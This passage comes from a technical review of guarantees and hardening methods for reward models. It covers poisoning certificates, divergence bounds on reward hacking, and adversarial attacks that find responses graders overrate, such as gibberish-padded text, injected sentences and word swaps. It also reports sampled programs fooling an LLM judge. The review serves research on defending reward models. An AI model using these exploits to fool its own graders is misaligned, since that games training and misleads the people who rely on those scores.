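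*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing a poisoning certificate for an actual reward model. The attacker observes training and chooses each poisoned example based on the model's current parameters. At each training step, the model receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability.

To bound the attacker's effect, they choose a function $\Lambda(\theta)$ of the model's parameters. Once training has settled into a steady state, the average change in $\Lambda$ from one step to the next is zero, so adding this change to the loss does not alter the loss's average. The average loss therefore cannot exceed

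$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\;\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\Lambda(\theta')] - \Lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where $z$ is the attacker's example and $\theta'$ is the set of parameters after the next update. Every choice of $\Lambda$ gives a valid bound. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions, which let them search for a tight bound efficiently.

The method was applied to a linear model that predicts ratings of helpfulness and correctness from fixed features from the language model BERT. The certificate bounds the model's average error on ordinary data under attack. It does not certify individual comparisons, or scores for the unusual responses that an optimised policy may write. Extending the approach to deep networks remains future work.

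For flipped labels, a linear head allows a more direct calculation. Let $u$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss for this pair is $(\sigma(w^\top u)-1)\,u$. Flipping the label changes it to $\sigma(w^\top u)\,u$, so the difference is $u$, whatever the current head. Before training begins, a developer can therefore calculate how any flip would change the pair's gradient.

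*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* uses this property for DPO with policies that are linear in fixed features. One of its methods removes the $K$ pairs whose flips would have the largest effect and then bounds how far any $K$ flips can move the trained parameters. The loss for a linear reward head on fixed features has the same form, so the argument should apply to it too.

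Such a bound would make the $\varepsilon$ in Ono and colleagues' method a limit on how far $K$ label flips can move the head. Every response with a radius above $\varepsilon$ would then have the same advantage sign as it would under clean labels.

However, the resulting limit on the head's movement can be discouragingly large. With 10,000 preference pairs, up to 100 flipped labels, and feature differences of length 1, the gradient on the attacked data differs from the clean gradient by at most 0.03. Dividing this difference by the minimum curvature of the loss gives the limit. The Pythia 1B reward model has 2,048 features, so its minimum curvature is at most 1/8,192 if training can move the head in every direction. The limit is then at least 247, compared with a radius of 0.4 for the more robust response in the earlier example.

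A quadratic penalty on the head's weights increases the curvature. Increasing it by 0.1 would reduce the limit to about 0.3, measured against a head trained on clean labels with the same penalty. But the penalty also shrinks the head, and no radius can exceed the head's length, so a stronger penalty may reduce the number of signs that can be certified.

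## Guarantees that limit the optimiser

The certificates described so far show that a grader's decision survives certain changes, but most do not limit how far its scores can be from the true reward. Another kind of guarantee limits this error by restricting the policy. A developer measures the grader's error on outputs from a reference policy, usually the model before optimisation, and then proves a limit on how much the error can grow when the policy moves a given distance from the reference. This limit depends on coverage, meaning how well the measured outputs represent those of the optimised policy. SignCert-PO also needed such a restriction, since it collapsed when its KL penalty was very weak.

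### Bounding the average error

Let $e(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the amount by which the grader overrates a response, and let $m$ be the average of $e^2$ over responses from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Let $w = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which optimisation has made a response more likely. The average error under the new policy $\pi$ is then an average over the old policy's responses, weighted by $w$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

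$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,m}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference policy, where $w$ is the new policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's. Because $w$ averages 1, $\chi^2$ equals the average of $w^2$ minus 1. If the new policy doubles the probability of half the reference policy's responses and drops the other half, the average of $w^2$ is 2. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the reference policy then has an average error of at most $0.1\sqrt{2} \approx 0.14$ under the new one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound for policies trained by RLHF.

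For best-of-N, the first factor has an exact formula. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The response wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be the winner, so $w = N u^{N-1}$, as Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, also derive. Since $u$ is uniformly distributed,

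$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2] = \int_0^1 N^2 u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

For large $N$ this is about $N/2$. Tied scores, if broken at random, only make it smaller.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mean squared error is 0.01. At $N = 16$ the factor is 8.26, so the average error is at most 0.29. From $N = 200$ onwards the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. At $N = 256$, for example, the factor is 128 and the bound is 1.13.

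The developer also has to estimate $m$ from a finite sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true value exceeds the average over 10,000 independent examples by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.015$$

with probability at most 1%. A measured value of 0.01 therefore shows only that $m$ is below about 0.025, and the bound at $N = 16$ rises to 0.46. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for averages this close to zero. The sharper Chernoff bound limits $m$ to 0.0133 with the same data and confidence, and the bound on the average error is then 0.33.

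Some graders reach the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Suppose a grader overrates the response at position $u$ by $0.557u^{15}$, which is close to zero for most responses and 0.56 for the highest-scoring one. Its mean squared error is 0.01, and its average error under best-of-16 is 0.29. A tighter bound therefore requires more information than the mean squared error. A better selection rule can't fully solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues cite a lower bound by Audrey Huang and others, which shows that every selection method does at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C m}$ worse than a chosen comparison policy for some combination of true reward and grader, where $C$ is the average of $w^2$ for that policy.

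If a grader only accepts or rejects, a mean squared error of 0.01 means it misjudges 1% of the reference policy's responses. The chance that it misjudges at least one of 16 samples is at most $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%, so best-of-16 returns a misjudged response at most 15% of the time. For best-of-256, the limit is 92%.

### Which quantities a developer can measure

Measuring the mean squared error requires true rewards for a sample of responses. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the error typically cannot be determined from preference labels, which only compare responses. A developer with an exact checker can measure the error, while one with a gold model can measure the distance to that model and has to trust that it is right.

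The new policy's score is easier to measure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is no KL term, 1,000 prompts with eight responses each are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.074 at 99% confidence, by Tang and colleagues' sampling bound. Most of that margin comes from the number of prompts, so drawing more responses per prompt hardly reduces it. If best-of-16 earns an average score of 0.9, its true reward is at least 0.9 − 0.074 − 0.46, or about 0.37. The sharper Chernoff bound raises this minimum to 0.49. Neither minimum is high enough to show that selection helped if the reference policy's true reward was 0.5.

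Prompts can shift as well as responses. Tang and colleagues split the coverage factor into one part for prompts and one for the policy. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use. The prompt part is then $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.05 + 0.5^2/0.95} \approx 2.3$, which raises the bound from 0.29 to 0.66.

The exact $\chi^2$ of a policy trained by reinforcement learning is unknown. A developer can estimate it from the probabilities that the two policies assign to sampled responses, but rare responses with a very large $w$ may dominate the average. Training code often clips the logarithm of $w$ for stability. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces the noise in the KL penalty but adds an error that more data does not remove.

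The factor can also be very large. Suppose a reference policy writes the lone opening sentence from Tiwari and colleagues' experiment once in a million responses, and the trained policy always writes it. The average of $w^2$ is then a million and its square root is 1,000, so with a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound on the average error is 100.

### KL bounds and heavy-tailed errors

Most training runs limit the KL divergence instead of $\chi^2$. A KL bound has to assume something about how often extreme errors occur. For any $t > 0$,

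$$t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t e}\big],$$

an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. Suppose the errors average $\mu$ under the reference policy and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The last term is then at most $t\mu + t^2s^2/2$, and choosing $t = \sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/s$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \mu + s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

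For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which follows from the same formula for $w$. It is 1.84 at $N = 16$ and only 4.55 at $N = 256$. The table compares the three bounds for a mean squared error of 0.01 and ignores sampling error. The KL column assumes normal tails with $\mu = 0$ and $s = 0.1$.

| N | χ² bound, any errors | KL bound, normal tails | Accept-or-reject grader |
|---|---|---|---|
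| 4 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 1.13 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The KL bound grows very slowly, but only because the assumption about tails rules out the errors that a policy could exploit most. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average error, although the theorem gives no rate. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. They also prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily large average error and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

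The construction changes the policy very little. Suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. For $t = 1000$, one response in a billion has an error that large. A new policy makes these responses a million times more likely, so that they occur once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average error rises by at least 1, because one response in 1,000 now has an error above 1,000. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.013. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the same rise in average error requires a KL divergence of about 0.00003.

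With the light tail $e^{-t}$, these responses are so rare that making them this common requires a KL divergence of about 1 for either value of $t$. In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time, so the true reward hardly changes and all the extra score is error.

The $\chi^2$ divergence of this policy is about 1,000 at $t = 1000$ and about a million at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, so a limit on $\chi^2$ would exclude it in both cases. This is a good reason to prefer $\chi^2$ when errors may be heavy-tailed, provided their mean square is finite.

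Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked normal or lighter-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also used gradients to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and the policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

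These tests measured the distribution of scores, and Kwa and colleagues infer from it that errors are probably light-tailed too. No sample of this size can rule out the attack described above, which used responses that occur once in a billion. A developer can remove the problem by bounding the reward, if the true reward is bounded as well. Kwa and colleagues give stock trading as an example of an unbounded true reward, where an agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to limit its losses beyond the clipping point.

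Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues' gold reward eventually fell, which suggests that real errors are not independent of the true reward. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero elsewhere. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to its starting value of zero, because extreme scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. Developers therefore most need to test the independence assumption, which requires true rewards for the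 highest-scoring responses.

### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the mean squared error with a correlation. They define a proxy reward as one whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They count optimisation as reward hacking only if it lowers the true reward below the base policy's. One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which average speed is the proxy and total commuting time determines the true reward. Higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time under ordinary driving, but not when an agent optimises speed.

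The guarantee follows from splitting the true reward in two. Rescale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If optimisation raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, the first part contributes $rg$. Cauchy–Schwarz limits how far the remainder can fall, which gives

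$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The $g^2$ term appears because the part of the policy's change that raises the proxy cannot also lower the remainder. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves this bound and trains policies to maximise it, which means optimising for the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method maximises $g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Writing the proxy as a multiple of the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, instead of the reverse, shows that the gain in true reward is at least this quantity divided by $r$.

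The two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, those with $g > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Liu and colleagues' newer bound therefore cannot certify an improvement where the older one fails to, but it guarantees a larger gain when both are positive. For best-of-16 with normally distributed scores, $g$ is 1.77 and $\chi^2$ is 7.26. With a correlation of 0.9, the newer bound guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations and the older one 0.66.

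The correlation needed to guarantee an improvement rises quickly with optimisation. For normally distributed scores, it must exceed 0.21 at $N = 2$, 0.42 at $N = 4$, 0.76 at $N = 16$ and 0.97 at $N = 256$.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues measure the $\chi^2$ divergence between two policies' occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that the policies visit. Current practice in RLHF penalises differences between the policies' choices of action, which can miss a single changed action that leads the agent to new states. Occupancy measures are infeasible to calculate exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimate the divergence from its output.

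This penalty achieved a higher true reward than penalising action choices in every environment tested, including traffic, pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than the older method's policies in five environments. They also report that robustness depends heavily on how accurately the occupancy is estimated. This matters because the proof holds for the true divergence, while training uses an approximation.

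A developer who has true rewards for a sample of the base policy's outputs can measure the correlation on that sample. Liu and colleagues instead choose a value for it, with lower values giving more caution. Neither method protects against behaviour that the base policy never shows, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward there. A language model technically meets the coverage condition because it gives every text some probability, but for sufficiently improbable texts $\chi^2$ is so large that the guarantee is empty.

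### How often the true reward can change direction

Under optimisation, true reward usually rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that expected true reward under best-of-$N$ has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. It could rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem also covers best-of-Poisson, a variant the paper introduces in which the number of samples is random. Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

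The published theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 1 again for those in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-N then earns

$$0.9^N - 0.5^N + 1 - 0.999^N.$$

Under best-of-N, the true reward can change direction twice as $N$ grows, for example from 0.40 at $N = 1$ to 0.61 at $N = 3$, 0.05 at $N = 50$ and 0.63 at $N = 1000$. It changes direction at most once if the average true reward at each proxy score changes direction at most once as the score rises.

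A developer can check this condition over the range of scores for which true rewards are available, but the top of the range matters most and has the fewest examples. In the example above, a random sample of 500 responses would have a 61% chance of including none from the top 0.1%. Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best $N$, but it needs true rewards too. The theorem therefore makes it easier to search for a peak but does not give its location.

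### A test with programs that can be run

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested best-of-N on 60 tasks with an exact true reward. Each task has a hidden program of four instructions, chosen from six operations such as adding one, doubling and squaring. A candidate program's true reward is the share of eight input–output examples that it reproduces when run. The learned grader scores programs without running them, using a linear model of which instructions and pairs of instructions appear, trained on 1,000 random programs per task.

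A random program earns a true reward of 0.079 on average. When the researchers selected programs by running them, the true reward rose steadily to 0.831 at $N = 2048$. When they selected by the learned grader's score, the true reward peaked near $N = 512$ and then fell to 0.104, while the score kept rising. Selection had lost nearly all its benefit, but 0.104 is still above 0.079, so no reward hacking had occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

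The fall did not recur in a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs. Under a weak grader, whose scores correlated at about 0.50 with the true reward, the true reward levelled off, at 0.191 for $N = 256$ and 0.184 for $N = 4096$. Under a stronger grader, with a correlation of about 0.77, it rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357. For normally distributed scores, the correlated-proxy bound would guarantee an improvement only up to $N = 5$ for the weak grader and $N = 17$ for the strong one, yet the true reward under both graders was still well above its starting point at $N = 4096$. The bound has to hold for the worst true reward with the given correlation, and the true reward in this experiment was much more favourable than that.

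Predictions that assume well-behaved errors can instead be too optimistic. If scores and true rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, best-of-N achieves exactly the fraction $\rho$ of the gain from perfect selection. This predicts a fraction of about 0.5 for the weak grader, but the actual fraction was 0.32 at $N = 4096$ because the grader's errors had a structure that selection could exploit.

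Reddy and Karmakar also had language models grade real Python programs without running them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 solutions per problem. With the same model as judge, selection achieved 84% of the reward available from perfect selection at $N = 2$ and 73% at $N = 32$. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the share fell from 86% to 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On 13% of the problems whose candidates differed in quality, ordinary sampling, with no instruction to deceive the judge, produced at least one program that passed at most 20% of its tests but was scored at 0.8 or higher by the weaker judge.

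### Noisy selection

Jain and colleagues limit optimisation by adding Gumbel noise of scale $\sigma$ to each score before choosing the highest. The chance of choosing a response is then proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\sigma}$. As $N$ grows, the method approaches the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength $\sigma$. It also provides differential privacy for the preference data.

The hacking gap is the average error of the selected response. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. The paper's main text gives the gap for ordinary best-of-N as growing "without bound" at the rate $\sigma_r/\log N$, but that quantity shrinks as $N$ grows. The proof in the appendix gives $\sigma_r\sqrt{\log N}$, which is a correct upper bound. The gap grows at this rate when all responses have the same true reward, because selection then depends only on the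 errors. With noise, the gap approaches the finite limit $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$.

With $\sigma_r = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit on the gap is 0.02 however many responses the policy samples, while ordinary best-of-256 could have a gap of 0.28. The 0.02 limit depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the same kind of assumption that fails in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample.

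A weaker guarantee holds without that assumption. If scores lie between 0 and 1, noisy selection cannot make any response more than $e^{1/\sigma}$ times as likely as it was before selection, whatever the value of $N$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the average of $w^2$ is therefore at most 7.4, and a mean squared error of 0.01 gives an average error of at most 0.27. Under ordinary best-of-N, the average of $w^2$ exceeds 7.4 before $N = 16$. Noisy selection is weaker, however, since a response scored 1 is only about seven times as likely to win as one scored 0. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.1 would make selection sharper, but the limit on $w$ would rise to about 22,000 and the guarantee would be vacuous.

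Jain and colleagues derive an optimal noise scale, $\sqrt{m/C}$, where $C$ is again the coverage factor of the comparison policy. If privacy requires no more noise than this, the optimal noise already provides it. They point out that $C$ is unknown, so a developer cannot check whether this holds. The privacy guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much one person's data can change any score, which is very hard to establish for a large reward model.

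The experiments used four reward models to select among 4,096 responses from Phi-3-Mini on three sets of questions. Ordinary best-of-N reduced accuracy below that of the original policy in four of the 12 combinations, by as much as 12.7%. Noisy selection improved accuracy in all 12, but ordinary best-of-N improved it more in seven of them, mostly with the stronger reward models. On the MATH problems with the best-performing reward model, for example, ordinary best-of-N raised accuracy by 10.8% and noisy selection by 9.1%. Noise therefore protects against losses from an unreliable grader but can reduce the gains from a reliable one.

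A second method from the same paper, which uses a $\chi^2$ penalty to reject low-scoring responses, did better than simple noise in every combination. Its guarantee requires only a mean squared error and bounded rewards, and the errors do not have to be normally distributed.

### Guarantees stated in terms of a learned cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a limit to harm. A second grader, the cost model, gives each response a cost from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds a threshold $d$:

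$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\{J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\}.$$

Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's average reward and cost, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The theorem states that if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the optimal policy's average cost is at most $d + \epsilon$. This holds because a policy that exceeded the limit $d$ by more than $\epsilon$ would incur a penalty greater than $R_{\max}$, so its total would be negative. A policy that respects the limit incurs no penalty and has a total of at least zero, so it would be better.

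That last step requires rewards that are never negative. The theorem as stated allows rewards from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, and the penalty must then be twice as large. For $\epsilon = 0.05$, a $\lambda$ of 20 is enough when rewards are between 0 and 1, but it has to be 40 when they are between −1 and 1.

The theorem also applies only to the exact optimum, and nobody can confirm that a training run has reached it. A developer can measure the finished policy's average cost directly, without needing the theorem. Because the limit applies to the average, a threshold of 0.5 would permit a policy that is certainly unsafe half the time and perfectly safe otherwise.

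Pandit and colleagues prove a stronger result for best-of-N. If at least one candidate has a cost of at most $d$, and the penalty is large enough, the selected response has a cost of at most $d + \epsilon$. The bound holds for each response separately and needs no assumption about training. A developer can verify every condition from the scores.

Both results concern the learned cost, and the cost model can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,500 labelled examples. It then passed 786 of 1,000 responses from an earlier safety-trained model, and human reviewers judged 72 of those unsafe. It passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the policy trained against it, and 56 of those 898 were unsafe. The unsafe share of passed responses was 9.2% for the earlier model and 6.2% for the policy, which gives no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the cost model.

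The cost model improved safety more than the penalty did. With the older cost model and training method, reviewers judged 64.0% of responses safe. Changing only the penalty raised this to 70.3%, and changing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%. Changing both raised it to 93.6%.

The bounds on how far the policy moves can turn a limit on learned cost into a limit on actual harm. If 5.6% of a policy's responses are unsafe ones that the cost model passes, the chance that ten samples include at least one is at most 44%. In the worst case, selection by score would return an unsafe response whenever the samples included one. In Pandit and colleagues' test with ten samples, reviewers judged 76 of the 80 selected responses safe, which leaves 5% unsafe. The measured error rate alone can't guarantee a limit below 44%, because it doesn't show whether the selection score favours the unsafe responses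 that the cost model misses.

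## Hardening without a certificate: adversarial training and checkable rewards

The bounds on an optimised policy's error shrink as the grader makes fewer mistakes, so developers also try to improve the grader, usually without proving anything about it. Adversarial training searches for responses that a reward model overrates and retrains the model to score them lower. For some tasks, a developer can replace the learned grader with a program that checks an answer, runs code or verifies a proof.

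### Training a policy to find a reward model's errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to attack a reward model. The attacker has to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly, and asking people to confirm each one would be slow. A second reward model therefore serves as a rough guide to quality. If $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ is the second model's, a response earns the attacker

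$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T,\\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, and $C$ is a penalty large enough to make the second case worse than the first. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21. A response that scores 3 with both earns −27.

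The researchers keep a response only if the disagreement between the two models is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses. Mild disagreement is a very weak predictor of quality. In one experiment, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for the attacker's.

The researchers build new preference pairs by marking each remaining response as rejected in favour of an ordinary response with an above-average score. Nobody has to label the pairs. The researchers add about 1,000 of them to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack again. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeds.

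Before this hardening, the attack almost always worked. In the gold-reward experiment, a strict success required the target to score a response above average while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, compared with none for synonym replacement and 1.3% for a policy trained for too long against the target.

The attack also worked against three leading public reward models. Human judges found that it succeeded 100% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

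Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against hardened reward models with 8 billion parameters. On real preference data, these policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. In the gold-reward experiment, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was less damage from reward hacking later in training. The full procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the attacker's outputs are too similar to one another.

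After two rounds, this attacker can no longer find flaws in the retrained model, but a failed attack gives no lower bound on robustness. The attacker is also designed to avoid mistakes that the second model shares with the target, since these greatly reduce its reward. A policy in ordinary training earns only the target's score, so it has no incentive to avoid these shared mistakes, which are also the weak point of ensembles.

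The result also depends on the judge. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged whether attacks on the retrained models succeeded. In the earlier attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the measured success rate was 83% with human judges, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with Llama 405B. The researchers acknowledge that language-model judges can miss successful attacks.

### Robustness to one attack and to others

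Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how well training against one attack protects a model from other attacks. For each of 100 prompts, they took one good response and three bad ones. They edited each bad response until it outscored the good one or the search reached 512 steps.

The researchers tried three kinds of edit. Crude edits swap characters or duplicate words. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens. The third kind uses another language model to generate plausible replacement words. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted any rise in its score as a successful attack.

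Three of the training methods alter a response $y$ to produce $y'$, using crude edits, HotFlip or an injected sentence. They then penalise the reward model if the altered version scores higher:

$$w\,\max\{0,\; r_\theta(x,y') - r_\theta(x,y)\}^2.$$

A fourth method perturbs the token embeddings in the direction that most increases the training loss. A fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores. The combined method uses the first four.

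The table shows the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

| Training | Crude edits | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Injected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
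| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Perturbed vectors | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on injected sentences almost eliminated that attack, but HotFlip still succeeded 92% of the time. Training against one attack can also make another easier. Using larger vector perturbations in training raised the success rate of injected sentences from 2.33% to 4.01%. In rerankers, which order search results, training on crude edits raised the success rate of injected sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

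The combined method gave the best overall protection and barely reduced accuracy, which averaged 62.9% on two preference benchmarks, compared with 63.3% without hardening. But plausible word swaps still defeated it 97% of the time. This is worrying because these edits produce fairly readable text, which is closer to what a policy would write than HotFlip's strings of unrelated tokens.

Paraphrase training did better in *reWordBench* (2025), where it roughly halved the accuracy lost on altered inputs in one difficult subset of a standard benchmark. The two results may differ because *reWordBench* applies predefined transformations, while Tamber and colleagues search through thousands of edits for one that works.

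The measured benefit of adversarial training can also depend on the size of the attacker's search. In one test, Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search query, before and after training it on crude edits. With up to 8,192 candidate texts per attack, training appeared to cut the success rate from 72.2% to 9.3%. With up to 131,072 candidates, the rate was 99.7% before training and still 78.0% afterwards. A policy tries far fewer responses to any one prompt, but reinforcement learning can carry a successful trick from one prompt to the next.

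Larger reward models were not reliably harder to attack. Among three Skywork models trained on 26 million preference pairs, crude edits defeated the 3-billion-parameter model 57.3% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 84.0% of the time.

Hardening slightly improved the policies trained afterwards. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained with the combined method's reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Policies trained against hardened models also tended to stay closer to the original policy. This is consistent with less reward hacking, but the researchers did not track a gold reward during training, so how much reward hacking remained is unknown.

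### Changing the features or the head

Adversarial training needs examples of failure. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead look for a cause in the ordinary training loss. They write a score as

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi,$$

where $w$ is the head, $h$ is the response's feature vector and $\psi$ is the angle between them. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls a little further if the gap between the preferred and rejected scores grows. In their experiments, the length of the head stayed close to 1, so training widened the gaps mainly through the features. The lengths of the feature vectors became more spread out, which the researchers identify as the main source of overoptimisation.

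Their remedy adds a penalty on the average score in each batch of $B$ preference pairs:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) + r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\right)^2.$$

The paper explains the effect by a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would pull in outliers one by one. But the gradient of this formula with respect to each score is the same for every response in the batch, because it depends only on the batch average. The penalty works less directly. If $\mu$ is the average score over all the data and $s$ is the sum of the two scores in a pair, the penalty averaged over random batches is

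$$\lambda\left(\mu^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{4B}\right).$$

It therefore discourages the model from scoring both responses to a prompt very high or both very low. With $\mu = 0$, a pair scored +10 and −10 adds nothing to this average.

Hong and colleagues report that regularisation raised the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter reward models on complex preference tasks by more than 5%. Policies trained against the regularised model wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. The shorter responses suggest that padding earned less reward. The experiments measure robustness to unfamiliar prompts and to responses from unfamiliar models, which is a milder test than a deliberate search for errors.

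In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) edit the reward model's head without changing its features. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one of similar style. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented legal authority and missing caveats. Eight public reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the flaw was missing caveats, one of these models did so in only 21% of pairs.

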